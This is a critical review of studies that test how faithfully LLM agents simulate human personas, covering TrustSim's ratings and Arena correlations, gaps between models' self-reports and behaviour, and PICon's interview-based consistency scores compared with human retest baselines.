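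The calculation for ratings also requires the spread of scores between items, which Huang and colleagues do not report. If some items are easier than others for every model, and the items' average scores over the fourteen models have a standard deviation of 0.5, then ten groups of 74 items drawn from a single pool would typically differ by about 0.18 from the lowest average to the highest. The observed range is 0.19, so on that assumption the ten disciplines could all be equally hard. Adding more models would not reduce the uncertainty much, since it comes from the choice of items.

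The low average in organisational behaviour comes from three models, GLM-4 (3.53), Mixtral (3.49) and Mistral-7B (3.44). The other eleven averaged 4.18, almost exactly their average over all disciplines. The three dips are too large to be due to chance. Even if a model's individual scores had a standard deviation of a full point, its average in one discipline would usually stay within about 0.25 of its average in the rest, and GLM-4's is 0.6 lower. General weakness does not explain the dips, because GPT-3.5-turbo, the weakest model overall, scored slightly higher in organisational behaviour than elsewhere. The two Claude models both had their lowest scores in political science, 3.80 for Claude-3-opus and 4.03 for Claude-3.5-sonnet. Models from one developer may share habits that lower their scores with particular characters, but identifying those habits would require reading the replies.

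### Whether better models make better simulators

Huang and colleagues conclude that a model's rating is "not strongly correlated" with its general performance. If they are right, researchers can't simply choose the most capable model, and simulations won't improve merely because models do.

Their measure of general performance is the Arena score. On the leaderboard described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a user types a question, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores on a scale like the one used to rate chess players. The 132-point gap between GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B in the table implies that users would prefer GPT-4o about 68% of the time. The score measures how much people like a model's answers, which only partly reflects its ability.

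The paper gives an Arena score and an average rating for every model but does not report the correlation between them, which is 0.69 when calculated from its table. Most social scientists would call that strong, but it falls to 0.25 without GPT-3.5-turbo and Mistral-7B, the two lowest models on both measures. With so few models, both correlations are very uncertain. The 95% intervals run from about 0.24 to 0.89 for fourteen models and from about −0.37 to 0.72 for twelve, even assuming the models are independent, which those from the same developer are not.

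Some of the Arena scores also appear to be wrong. The paper gives Mixtral-8×7B, a fairly weak model from 2023, a score of 1251 and sixth place, just ahead of Claude-3-opus. Two other papers that collected Arena data, *MixEval* (2024) and *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), both list it at 1114. The second also lists Qwen-2.5-72B at 1259 and its predecessor, Qwen2-72B, at 1187, which is the score the TrustSim paper gives Qwen-2.5-72B. The likeliest explanation is that Huang and colleagues copied scores from neighbouring or similarly named entries. A leaderboard snapshot from September 2024, preserved in Klu's *What is the LMSYS Chatbot Arena Leaderboard?*, lists another Mistral model, Mistral-Large-2407, at 1250.

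Replacing those two scores changes the result considerably:

| Models included | Correlation, scores as printed | Correlation, Mixtral and Qwen corrected |
|---|---|---|
| All fourteen | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Without GPT-3.5-turbo and Mistral-7B | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Without Mixtral-8×7B as well | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Two other entries are doubtful, but neither weakens the correlation. GPT-4o-mini's score is 1314 in the paper but 1273 in the snapshot, and using the lower figure raises the correlation over fourteen models to 0.84. GLM-4's score in the paper, 1207, matches that of a proprietary version, GLM-4-0520, in the snapshot, but the paper's appendix describes the tested model as open-weight, with 9 billion parameters. Leaving GLM-4 out barely changes the correlation. Klu is a software vendor and warns that parts of its old table are unreliable, so these two corrections are less certain than the ones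 for Mixtral and Qwen.

The corrected figures suggest that general ability separates the three poor simulators from the other eleven models, but predicts the order of those eleven much less well. Their ratings all lie between 4.08 and 4.36, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation. The interval around their correlation of 0.28 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.75, so the relationship among the better models could be fairly strong or absent.

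Huang and colleagues support their claim with particular pairs of models, but only some of these pairs are evidence for it. They describe Claude-3-opus as the best of the Claude series and note that Claude-3.5-sonnet beats it at simulation. But Claude-3.5-sonnet also has the higher Arena score in their table, 1268 to 1248, so the pair fits a positive correlation. They also see no meaningful difference in ratings between Mixtral-8×7B and Mistral-7B. With the corrected score, the two models are only 42 points apart in the Arena, so similar ratings are expected. The result looks surprising only with the uncorrected scores of 1251 and 1072. The Llama models do support the claim. Llama-3-70B clearly outscores GPT-4o, and the small Llama-3.1-8B at least matches GPT-4o-mini, although Arena users preferred the OpenAI model in both cases.

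Other studies give mixed evidence on whether more capable models simulate people better. *SimBench* (2025), which compares simulated answers with those of real groups, finds that larger models simulate better and that simulation ability correlates with knowledge-intensive reasoning. *Persistent Personas?* finds that models answer less well when they play a persona and that this loss is smaller in larger models, though it remains in Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested how well eighteen leading model versions of 2025 could play villains and found almost no link with Arena rank. The correlation between the two scores in their table works out at 0.04. Here too the range is narrow, with only 71 Arena points between the highest model and the lowest. Even so, Arena would have been a poor guide to choosing a model to simulate unpleasant people, since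 the three models tied for first on Arena came fourth, twelfth and fourteenth at playing villains.

### The agreeable narcissist

Arena users reward helpful, pleasant answers, but many of the people social scientists study are not helpful or pleasant. Polite output can therefore make a simulation less accurate, as TrustSim's narcissistic psychologist shows. When asked about differing opinions, Mistral-7B's version ended by promising to keep an open mind and scored 1 out of 5. GPT-4o-mini's version scored 4. He finds that his colleagues "lack the depth of understanding that I possess" and listens to them mainly to pick their arguments apart. GPT-4o's evaluation said that he should have been more openly dismissive and criticized a polite remark about the importance of collaboration.

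Mistral-7B had clearly processed the persona, because its first two sentences repeat much of it. After the word "However", the psychologist starts to sound like an ideal employee who values constructive criticism. A plausible reason is that training a model to be a helpful assistant makes conciliatory phrases more likely in almost any context. A short persona has to counteract this tendency at every word, and a long answer gives it many chances to return. The question makes this worse, because asking someone how he handles differing opinions sounds like a job interview, where the right answer is well known.

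Mistral-7B is also a weak model, so a single reply cannot show whether it failed from agreeableness or from lack of skill. Yi and colleagues provide a better test, because their models were among the best of 2025. They took 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels, and asked each model to continue a scene in character. A judge model listed everything out of character and deducted points for each item according to its seriousness. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for good but flawed characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Almost three-quarters of the decline comes between the flawed characters and the egoists, who are selfish and manipulative but not out to hurt anyone. The psychologist falls somewhere near the boundary between those two groups. Letting models reason before they answered did not help, and the average for villains went from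 2.59 to 2.57.

Yi and colleagues blame these failures on safety training, which teaches models to be honest, harmless and considerate. They infer this from the pattern of failures and did not compare a model before and after such training. Some of their results fit the explanation poorly. Negative traits such as cruelty did have a larger average penalty than positive ones (3.41 against 3.16). But the penalty for loyal characters was 3.43 among the paragons and 3.74 among the villains, at least as high as the penalty for manipulative characters, even though no developer trains a model to avoid loyalty. Villains may also be harder to write, since a convincing schemer has to hide what he wants.

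Models can also fail by making a villain too openly hostile, rather than too polite. In one scene, a scheming queen tries to charm her way into a rival king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had her call him an "arrogant fool" and had him threaten to send her back in pieces. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a wary exchange of hints and provocations. Claude's version loses the character as much as excessive politeness would, because it replaces manipulation with shouting. A researcher who checks only that an unpleasant character sounds unpleasant would miss this failure.

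TrustSim's published scores cannot show how common either failure is, because Huang and colleagues group the items by discipline. The psychologist counts towards psychology, where models had their second-highest average. Scoring pleasant and unpleasant characters separately would measure agreeableness better than scoring by discipline, and could be done with the models' existing answers.

Another problem is that the answer key requires the psychologist to be openly dismissive when asked how he treats his colleagues. Many arrogant people would say they are fair-minded, and some would believe it. GPT-4o-mini lost a mark partly for tact that a real narcissist might show when describing himself, and Mistral-7B's closing promise to consider feedback objectively would be believable from a man who then ignored all of it. The only way to tell whether a model is playing a vain man or has slipped back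 into being a helpful assistant is to see what the character does when a colleague disagrees with him.

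## Tests of whether agents act as they describe themselves

TrustSim tests its narcissistic psychologist only with questions about himself, never by putting him in front of a colleague who disagrees. Its paired questions are based on a finding in *Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), where a model's rating of its own personality differed sharply from the one shown in its longer answers. Li and colleagues gave nine models the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire that scores openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism from 1 to 5. The models then wrote open-ended responses to short scenarios, and two LLM judges scored the responses for the same traits. Mixtral-8×7B rated itself 2 for extraversion, while the judges scored its scenario responses 5.

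The study used only five scenarios for five traits, so the 5 is based on very little text. Li and colleagues say that people show similar discrepancies because rating scales invite socially desirable answers. They also found that telling a model to play a personality changed both kinds of score, which suggests that a persona affects more than questionnaire answers. Later studies have had less encouraging results.

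### From questionnaires to behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared models' answers to questionnaires with their behaviour in tasks that psychologists use. In one task, the model is told that some cards earn points and others lose them, and decides how many of 32 to turn over. In another, it answers a moral dilemma, is told that a user disagrees, and then keeps or changes its answer. Research on people predicts which traits should affect behaviour in each task, and in which direction (extraverts, for example, take more risks). Across twelve models, only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the predicted direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

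Han and colleagues also found that telling models to play an agreeable person greatly changed how they described themselves but barely changed how much they gave way to users. They used the models' answers to predict which ones had received the persona. An increase of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had received it by about 50 (e^3.95), while the same increase in giving way to users multiplied the odds by 1.03 (e^0.03).

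The 24% figure is weaker evidence of a mismatch between self-description and behaviour than it seems. The models had no persona in that part of the study, and each model's runs differed only in temperature, random draw and the wording of a default system prompt, so there was little variation in personality for behaviour to reflect. Broad traits also predict single acts poorly in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20.

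Much the same team then tried a more specific questionnaire. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked eleven models about the very behaviour they were going to test, for instance how carefully they intended to turn cards in this game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. When the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation, the models came close, at 0.40 over three tasks, while the best Big Five traits reached only 0.07. (The 0.40 leaves out a fourth task, on stereotyping, where stronger professed intentions to avoid bias went with more of it.)

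The correlation between how models described themselves and how they acted fell from 0.47 to −0.07 for giving way to users when the questionnaire was moved to a separate conversation. For honesty it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but nine of the eleven models no longer showed a positive link overall. Adding thirty personas made the self-reports steadier from one conversation to the next but did not restore the link in any of the nine models. Some of the apparent consistency between self-reports and behavior therefore arises because the earlier answer is still in the prompt and influences the next one. Studies that pair questions as TrustSim does could avoid this by putting them in separate conversations.

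In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance between words and actions. They gave fourteen models personas that were high or low on one trait, and twelve of the models strayed further from the target in their decisions than in their self-reports. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the target by an average of 0.31 points on the questionnaire and 0.54 in its decisions. A partial remedy is to have the agent, before deciding, state its traits, identify which of them the situation involves, and plan a response that fits. This reduced the average gap between self-report and decision by 21% across thirteen models. In a comparison on seven models, reminding the agent of its persona reduced the gap by about four-fifths as much.

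For a simulated experiment, it may be more useful to test whether a model's general beliefs about people match how its agents behave. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game in which a player receives $10 and sends some of it to a stranger. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the stranger may return part of it. The researchers asked three models how attributes such as age and openness affect trust, then had 50 personas play. All three models predicted correctly that more open agents would send more. But when asked to predict the amounts in dollars, the share of variation that openness explained in the predictions differed by more than 50 percentage points from the share it explained in the games. One model ranked age groups by trust in exactly the reverse of the order its own simulation produced, though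 50 personas are too few to rank several age groups reliably.

Newer models still have this problem. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked fourteen models each question ten times, shuffling the options, and compared the answers with what the models did in everyday tasks. The self-reports did not reliably identify a model's most common behaviour.

### Latent Profiling

Most of these studies compare an agent's self-description with a decision it makes alone. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) compare the self-description with a conversation between two agents. Their method, Latent Profiling, uses a short survey to reveal each agent's "latent profile" before it talks to anyone. Behavioural coherence, in their sense, is a demanding form of internal consistency because theories about people determine which behaviour counts as consistent with the profile.

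The procedure has five stages. The researchers choose one of nine topics, ranging from whether Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi to whether taxes help meet society's needs. They build agents from 960 combinations of region, age, gender, education and type of neighbourhood. Each combination has five versions, one with no added opinion and four with a mild or firm stance for or against. For example, the firm version in favour of taxes says the agent likes them immensely.

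In the third stage, each agent first takes two surveys on its own. In one, it rates its agreement with the topic statement from 1 to 5, which measures its preference. In the other, it answers nine yes-or-no questions that measure its openness to influence, such as whether it often second-guesses its choices after hearing someone else's opinion. The researchers then pair agents to cover many combinations of preference, openness and stance, and each pair talks for up to five turns per agent. An LLM judge then scores how much the two agree, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement).

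Mooney and colleagues took six hypotheses from theories of attitudes and persuasion and tested them on nine models. The detailed results are for Gemma-3-12B, the largest:

| Hypothesis | Result for Gemma-3-12B | Models that pass (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs agree less as their preferences diverge | Agreement falls from 3.76 for identical preferences to 1.90 for opposite extremes | 5 |
| Firm stances raise agreement between allies and lower it between opponents | Agreement rises by 0.48 between allies, but also by 0.20 between opponents | 1 |
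| A shared dislike unites a pair as much as a shared liking | 2.6 for a shared dislike, 4.8 for a shared liking | 0 |
| Among pairs with identical preferences, it makes no difference how contentious the topic is | Agreement shifts by up to 0.71 points | 0 |
| More open pairs agree more | They do | 7 |
| Among opponents, the least open pairs agree least | The least open pairs agree most | 1 |

The agents seem to behave much like people in the first and fifth rows, but the other rows suggest that they drift towards agreement for reasons unrelated to their profiles. Opponents with firm stances still disagree, but less than other opponents do, even though the instruction should have made them disagree more.

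Some of the failures may be measurement errors. In one conversation printed in the paper, two agents both prefer autumn to spring. One calls autumn the best season, the other complains that spring is muddy and full of sneezes, and the judge scores their agreement at 2 out of 5 on every turn. Two agents who both oppose immigration score 2 and then 1. But two who both prefer mountains to beaches, and express this by praising mountains, reach 5. Perhaps the judge sometimes scored whether the agents agreed with the opening question ("Do you think that Spring is better than Fall?") rather than with each other. If so, the 2.6 for shared dislikes is too low. This could also explain part of the difference between topics, since that difference is largest among pairs with a shared dislike.

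The openness score is also flawed because it counts every "yes" as a sign of openness, including a "yes" to being comfortable with disagreement and to standing firm on well-researched decisions. An agent that gives the most stubborn answer to every question therefore scores 2, while an agent that scores 0 has said that it is uncomfortable disagreeing and does not stand firm. This error matters most for the least open pairs, which are the subject of the sixth hypothesis.

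Neither fault obviously explains the 0.20 rise between opponents. But that comparison pools all the topics, and the opponents without firm instructions may have come disproportionately from topics that produce sharper arguments.

### The self-anchored test

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favourable result. The researchers tested agents that imitate ordinary chatbot users. Because these users' personalities are unknown, they judged each agent's other answers against its self-description.

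The agent first takes an 18-item questionnaire five times, with the items in a different order each time. The questionnaire covers six narrow traits: assertiveness, respectfulness, productiveness, emotional volatility, intellectual curiosity and creative imagination. The agent's score on each trait is the median of its five results. For 61% of a set of 9,000 such scores, all five results were the same.

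The agent then faces 30 everyday situations, five per trait, and chooses among set courses of action in each. The researchers scored each option from 1 to 5 in advance, so this part needs no judge. Finally, the agent answers 18 open-ended prompts, three per trait, by recounting how it behaved in concrete situations. An LLM judge scores each answer three times against a written scale, and the researchers average the scores.

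Consistency is the correlation between the self-report and each of the other two sets of scores. For one persona, with x for its self-reported scores and y for its scenario scores,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²], summed over the six traits.

Zhang and colleagues built personas from 75 famous characters and public figures and from 200 anonymous users in two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. For the famous personas, the average correlation ranged from 0.74, when the agent received only raw dialogue, to 0.92, when the prompt stated the traits outright. Correlations for the anonymous users fell in the same range.

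These figures may overstate the agents' performance. If every agent described itself as respectful and calm and chose respectful, calm options, the per-persona correlations would be high even if all the agents were identical. Correlating across personas, one trait at a time, avoids this problem because it tests whether, for example, the agents that call themselves more assertive than others also act more assertively.

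A correlation also ignores differences in level. Suppose an agent rates itself 5, 4, 5, 2, 4 and 4 on the six traits, and its scenario choices earn 4, 3, 4, 1, 3 and 3. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every score has dropped by a point. The concordance coefficient penalises such shifts:

2s_xy / [s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²] = 2 / (1 + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.67,

where s_xy is the covariance of the two sets of scores and s_x² and s_y² are their variances. The table shows both measures across personas, averaged over the six traits:

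| Personas | Scenario choices: correlation | Scenario choices: concordance | Open-ended answers: correlation | Open-ended answers: concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous characters and people | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| WildChat users | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| LMSYS users | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.42 |

The agents' self-descriptions predict which agents will be more assertive or volatile than the others, but they are worse at predicting how assertive or volatile an agent will be, especially in what it says.

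Visitors to a website called the Personality Database vote on the traits of the famous personas, which provides an outside standard for the agents' self-reports. The self-reports correlated with these votes at 0.62 on average. The correlation reached 0.95 when the prompt stated the traits, but those traits came from the same votes, so the agents were largely repeating the prompt. It was about 0.30 for personas built from dialogue, even though those agents were highly self-consistent. The votes are a rough standard because they cover only the five broad traits.

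Personas that matched their own self-reports more closely also tended to match the votes more closely, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.44. Zhang and colleagues recommend the test for comparing ways of building a persona, but do not treat it as a measure of how closely personas resemble real people.

Agents are most consistent when their persona specifies how they behave. *"Hot-Blooded" vs. "Cold-Blooded"* (Fu, 2026) simulated four eight-year-old boys with different patterns of aggression and found large, stable differences in their behaviour. But one boy's persona describes him as lashing out before he can think, so his outbursts mainly show that the model follows instructions. Most survey personas don't describe behaviour this directly, so the model has to infer it.

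### Why the two tests disagree

Model size could explain the difference in results. Mooney and colleagues used models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the smallest model in Zhang and colleagues' study has 31 billion. Two of the three smallest models failed all six of the Latent Profiling tests, and Han and colleagues also found better results in larger models. In their study, the self-reports of Qwen3-235B pointed in the humanlike direction 82% of the time, compared with 43–50% for smaller Llama and Qwen models. But Yang and colleagues found that the gap between self-report and decision grew with model size within the same Qwen3 family. The average squared difference, in points, rose from 0.23 for the model with 8 billion parameters to 0.85 at 32 billion and 1.54 at 235 billion. The largest was a reasoning version, which may account for some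 of the increase. Running Latent Profiling on a large current model would be the simplest way to find out how much size matters, but nobody appears to have done so.

The two tests also require different behaviour. Zhang and colleagues' agents answer alone, so nobody contradicts them. In Latent Profiling, a partner's words are added to the prompt at every turn, and they make a model trained to be agreeable more likely to agree. Kocielnik and colleagues found that giving way to others was the behaviour that depended most on the rest of the conversation. An agent playing the narcissistic psychologist might choose every dismissive option when answering alone but concede politely when a colleague argued with him.

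A third difference, which may matter more than the other two, is that Zhang and colleagues report average relationships. The Latent Profiling agents also do well on averages, since the fall from 3.76 to 1.90 is a strong relationship between self-report and behaviour. Their failures appeared only when Mooney and colleagues added conditions, such as comparing pairs that share a dislike with pairs that share a liking. The self-anchored test has no equivalent step, but researchers could add one, for example by checking whether assertive agents still push their views when the other person is their boss. The same agents could therefore produce both sets of results.

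Finally, a shared response style could inflate the self-anchored correlations, because the same model fills in the questionnaire, chooses the actions and writes the long answers. The situations may also be so transparent that the agent is effectively answering the questionnaire again. As Anthis and colleagues noted, models' traits correlate with one another more strongly than people's do, so a general tendency to give admirable answers could raise agreement on every trait at once. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a trait's scores from the three methods agreed more closely with each other than with scores for other traits. The scores did so in 63–75% of comparisons, depending on the personas. Agents' behaviour also matched their own self-reports better than those of other personas. A single response style is therefore unlikely to explain all the agreement, but Zhang and colleagues say they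 cannot rule out a smaller contribution.

LLM judges may add to the problem by agreeing with models' self-reports more than people do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 151 people and three LLM judges rate samples of each model's writing, produced without personas. The models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. On one trait, how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ones. This difference is just significant (p = 0.04) and comes from one trait out of five, so it is suggestive at most. It casts some doubt on the open-ended half of the self-anchored test, but the scenario choices, which no judge scores, agree with the questionnaire even more closely.

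### Whether people would pass

Neither study ran its test on people. The nearest human comparison comes from Yang and colleagues, who had up to 94 people take a personality questionnaire and then make eleven decisions, each designed to reveal one narrow trait. The correlations between questionnaire and decision ranged from 0.21 to 0.54. These are probably too high, because the researchers revised or replaced any task that did not correlate significantly. On the squared-difference measure, people scored 0.445, or a typical difference of about two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale. GPT-4o scored 0.283, so its self-reports and decisions matched better than people's did. The small model Qwen3-1.7B also had a better match than people, but only because nearly all its scores were close to the midpoint.

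By this standard, the self-anchored correlations of 0.69 to 0.80 between agents' self-descriptions and their scenario choices look too high to be realistic. The tasks differ, and easier situations would raise the human figures too. But people often describe themselves as organised and then miss a deadline, so choosing the personas or models that act most consistently with their self-descriptions could reduce fidelity, as pushing for persona consistency can.

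People would probably pass some of the Latent Profiling tests easily. Two people who hate spring seldom have trouble agreeing about it, so the low score for shared dislikes would be a real failure if the judge's scores are right. The hypothesis that topics make no difference is more doubtful, because two keen supporters of taxation can still argue about who should pay, while two people who prefer Coca-Cola have little to disagree about. A model passes this test only if the researchers detect no difference between topics, so almost any group would fail with a large enough sample, including a group of people.

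The test of the least open opponents is also strict, because their agreement must be significantly lower than that of every other openness pairing after correcting for the number of comparisons. If there were ten independent comparisons, each with a 90% chance of detecting a true difference, a perfectly humanlike group would pass all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Such a group could also fail because stubborn people sometimes politely pretend to agree to end a pointless argument.

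Researchers could settle much of this by giving a few hundred people the same two surveys, pairing them for short written conversations on the same topics, and scoring the conversations with the same judge. If human pairs who share a dislike also scored around 2.6, the problem would be the judge.

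## Tests that question an agent repeatedly

Most personas contain only a few facts, and the model invents the rest as it answers. Each invention limits what the agent can say later without contradicting itself. In one interview by Kim and colleagues, an agent introduced itself as a retired school librarian, then contradicted this by saying that it worked at an elementary school in Mississippi. TrustSim has only two questions per scenario, so it cannot catch this kind of error. Fifty answers from one agent form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three, and any of them could contain a contradiction.

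A long conversation can also weaken the persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence of significant drift within as few as eight rounds. One proposed cause is that the persona is described at the start of the text, so it influences each new word less as the text grows. In *Persistent Personas?*, seven models held dialogues of more than 100 rounds, and their answers under a persona gradually became more like the answers they gave without one.

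### How PICon works

Kim and colleagues took the method for their test, PICon, from a declassified 1954 CIA report on the Hungarian secret police. The report describes three ways to expose a false identity: ask connected questions about details of the person's life, confront them with outside facts, and have them repeat their story.

The interview opens with ten questions from the World Values Survey on topics such as birth year, children, education and religion. GPT-5 then asks forty follow-up questions, each building on earlier answers. It is instructed to assume that the agent's identity is fabricated and to demand names and specifics. If the agent has a job, GPT-5 asks for the employer, then the job title, the manager's name and the office location.

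Meanwhile another model picks out claims that a web search could check, such as the existence of a company. GPT-5 runs the search and asks the agent whether the result matches what the agent meant. At the end, the agent answers the ten opening questions again. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then grades the whole transcript. On 200 answers, the judge's agreement with human annotators was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, close to the annotators' agreement with each other, which was 0.89.

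The judge compares each answer with everything the agent has said before, because some contradictions involve more than two statements. One agent made these three:

1. Its spouse's name, as written on the marriage certificate, is X.
2. X died in October 2004.
3. The date on the marriage certificate is 27 June 2018.

Together, the three statements mean that the agent married X almost fourteen years after X died, though any two of them can both be true. A widow can name her late husband, and someone who knew an X who died in 2004 can marry another person in 2018. The second statement also mentions an online tribute, so the agent may have accepted a search result about a stranger with the same name. If so, PICon's own web check helped to cause the contradiction.

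### The three scores

An agent that refuses every question never contradicts itself. PICon's internal consistency score therefore combines two quantities. Cooperativeness, C, is the share of questions that get a substantive answer. The non-contradiction rate, N, is

N = 1 − (answers that contradict earlier ones) / (all answers after the first substantive one).

The score is their harmonic mean:

internal consistency = 2CN / (C + N).

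Suppose an agent answers 5 of 50 questions and never contradicts itself, so that C = 0.1 and N = 1. The ordinary average would be 0.55, but the harmonic mean is 0.2 / 1.1 ≈ 0.18. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so an agent that evades most questions scores low even if it never contradicts itself.

Evasive answers still count in the denominator of N, which hides contradictions among the few real answers. A very evasive agent's score therefore depends almost entirely on how often it evades questions. If an agent answers 10 of 50 questions and contradicts itself in five of them, N is still 1 − 5/49 ≈ 0.90 and the score is 0.33. With no contradictions, the score would also be 0.33.

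External consistency is agreement between the agent's factual claims and the outside world. Its formula has the same form:

external consistency = 2PV / (P + V).

V (coverage) is the share of turns that contain a checkable claim. P is the share of confirmed claims that the web evidence does not refute, averaged over turns. The check covers only things like schools and companies, and does not test whether the agent's life story is true.

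Retest consistency is the simplest of the three:

retest consistency = (opening questions that get the same answer again) / (opening questions asked).

### Results for people and agents

Kim and colleagues gave the same interview to 63 people, who typed their answers into a web page, and to ten agents from each of eight groups. The agents in one group imitate public figures and come from Character.ai, a commercial service. Two groups, OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM, run on models fine-tuned to play personas. The other five all run on Gemini 3 Flash and differ in the background material the model receives. The last column of the table shows how often agents gave the same answers in a new conversation.

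| Group | Non-contradiction | Cooperativeness | Internal consistency | External consistency | Retest, same conversation | Retest, new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 | – |
| Nemotron | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
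| DeepPersona | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Descriptive Personas | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

Kim and colleagues write that Human Simulacra was the best group on internal consistency, but their tables put Nemotron ahead by 0.02. The sentence is probably left over from an earlier version of the study, which did not include Nemotron. With ten agents per group, a gap that small is not meaningful. When they drew new samples from the larger groups, the average for Descriptive Personas rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

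People lead Nemotron only because they answer more of the questions. Five of the eight groups contradicted themselves less often than people did. The human rate of 6% is about three contradictions per interview, and some of these may be typing slips or errors by the judge. The human sample was also fairly narrow. Most participants were in their twenties to forties, many were Korean, and all answered in English.

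Whether evasion matters depends on what the agent is for. Each Twin-2K-500 agent draws on one real person's answers to more than 500 survey questions, which are unlikely to include details such as a manager's name. An agent scores lower if it declines to invent the name than if it makes one up. Kim and colleagues also interviewed one agent from each group, keeping each interview to a single topic. The Twin-2K-500 agent scored 0.88 on its education but 0.11 on its field of work. The Character.ai agent kept answering but contradicted itself more, and its score fell from 0.75 to between 0.49 and 0.60. A low score may therefore mean only that the persona lacks biographical detail, which matters more for a simulated patient than for a survey respondent.

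Character.ai's lead over people on external consistency is misleading for a similar reason. Web evidence refuted about 21% of its confirmed claims, compared with 5% of people's. It scored higher because 66% of its turns contained a checkable claim, compared with 51% of people's, and public figures are easy to look up. A web search can't verify a person's childhood memory, even when the person describes it truthfully.

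### Asking again

When a question is repeated in the same conversation, the agent can see its first answer and only has to repeat it. Most groups did about as well as people, who lost marks for replies such as "I already answered that". But three groups did badly, and one agent changed its birth year from 1999 to 1944.

Agents don't have that help in a new conversation. The five groups on Gemini 3 Flash gave the same answer 79–92% of the time, so each agent changed about one or two of its ten basic facts on average. With the randomness switched off and the questions shuffled, the groups gave the same answer 83–95% of the time, so the order of the questions was enough to change some answers. Kim and colleagues report no human figure for this part, but few people would change their birth year or their number of children.

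Inconsistency is a serious problem for simulated surveys that put each question in a separate conversation. If the persona leaves out religion, the same agent may answer one question as a devout believer and the next as an atheist. Researchers can largely prevent this by stating in the persona every fact the study depends on.

A retest at the end of an interview also cannot show when an answer changed. *SPASM* (2026), a system for generating long dialogues, asks a fixed set of questions in a separate copy of the conversation before every turn, so the real conversation is undisturbed. It then measures how far the answers have moved from the original ones by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. This may work well for changes of attitude, but two sentences that differ only in a birth year could have almost identical representations.

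### How consistent people are

When a test repeats questions about opinions, an agent's answers should be as consistent as people's are. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) provide one of the best measurements of people's consistency in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, gave them surveys, economic games and experiments, and repeated everything except the interview about two weeks later. Participants gave the same answer to 79.5% of questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. Their personality scores from the two sessions correlated at 0.95. In the games, their second choices differed from their first by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

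*Twin-2K-500* (2025), the paper behind the agents of that name, reports a similar human figure of 81.7% over 17 tasks, with partial credit for near misses on numerical questions. Agents built from the data reached 71.7%. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), a study of whether such agents can replace some survey answers, reports this as about 87.7% of the human benchmark.

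Such percentages sound better than they are. The best simulations that Park and colleagues built without fine-tuning combined interviews with survey answers and matched 72.8% of participants' answers, or 92% of the human figure. But always choosing the sample's most common answer matched 59.3%, which is already 75% of the human figure and requires no knowledge of the individual. A more informative measure is how much of the distance between that baseline and the human figure a simulation covers:

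(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 0.67.

Simulations that used only demographic facts matched 60.4% of answers. That is 76% of the human figure, but only about 5% of the distance from the baseline to the human figure.

A simulation can also predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them. Suppose every question has two options and people give their usual answer 88% of the time. They will repeat themselves on 0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 79% of questions, but a simulation that always gives the usual answer will be right 88% of the time. A good simulation could therefore beat the human retest figure at predicting individuals. An agent meant to imitate how much people vary should instead match that figure, and it can fail by being either more or less consistent than people are.

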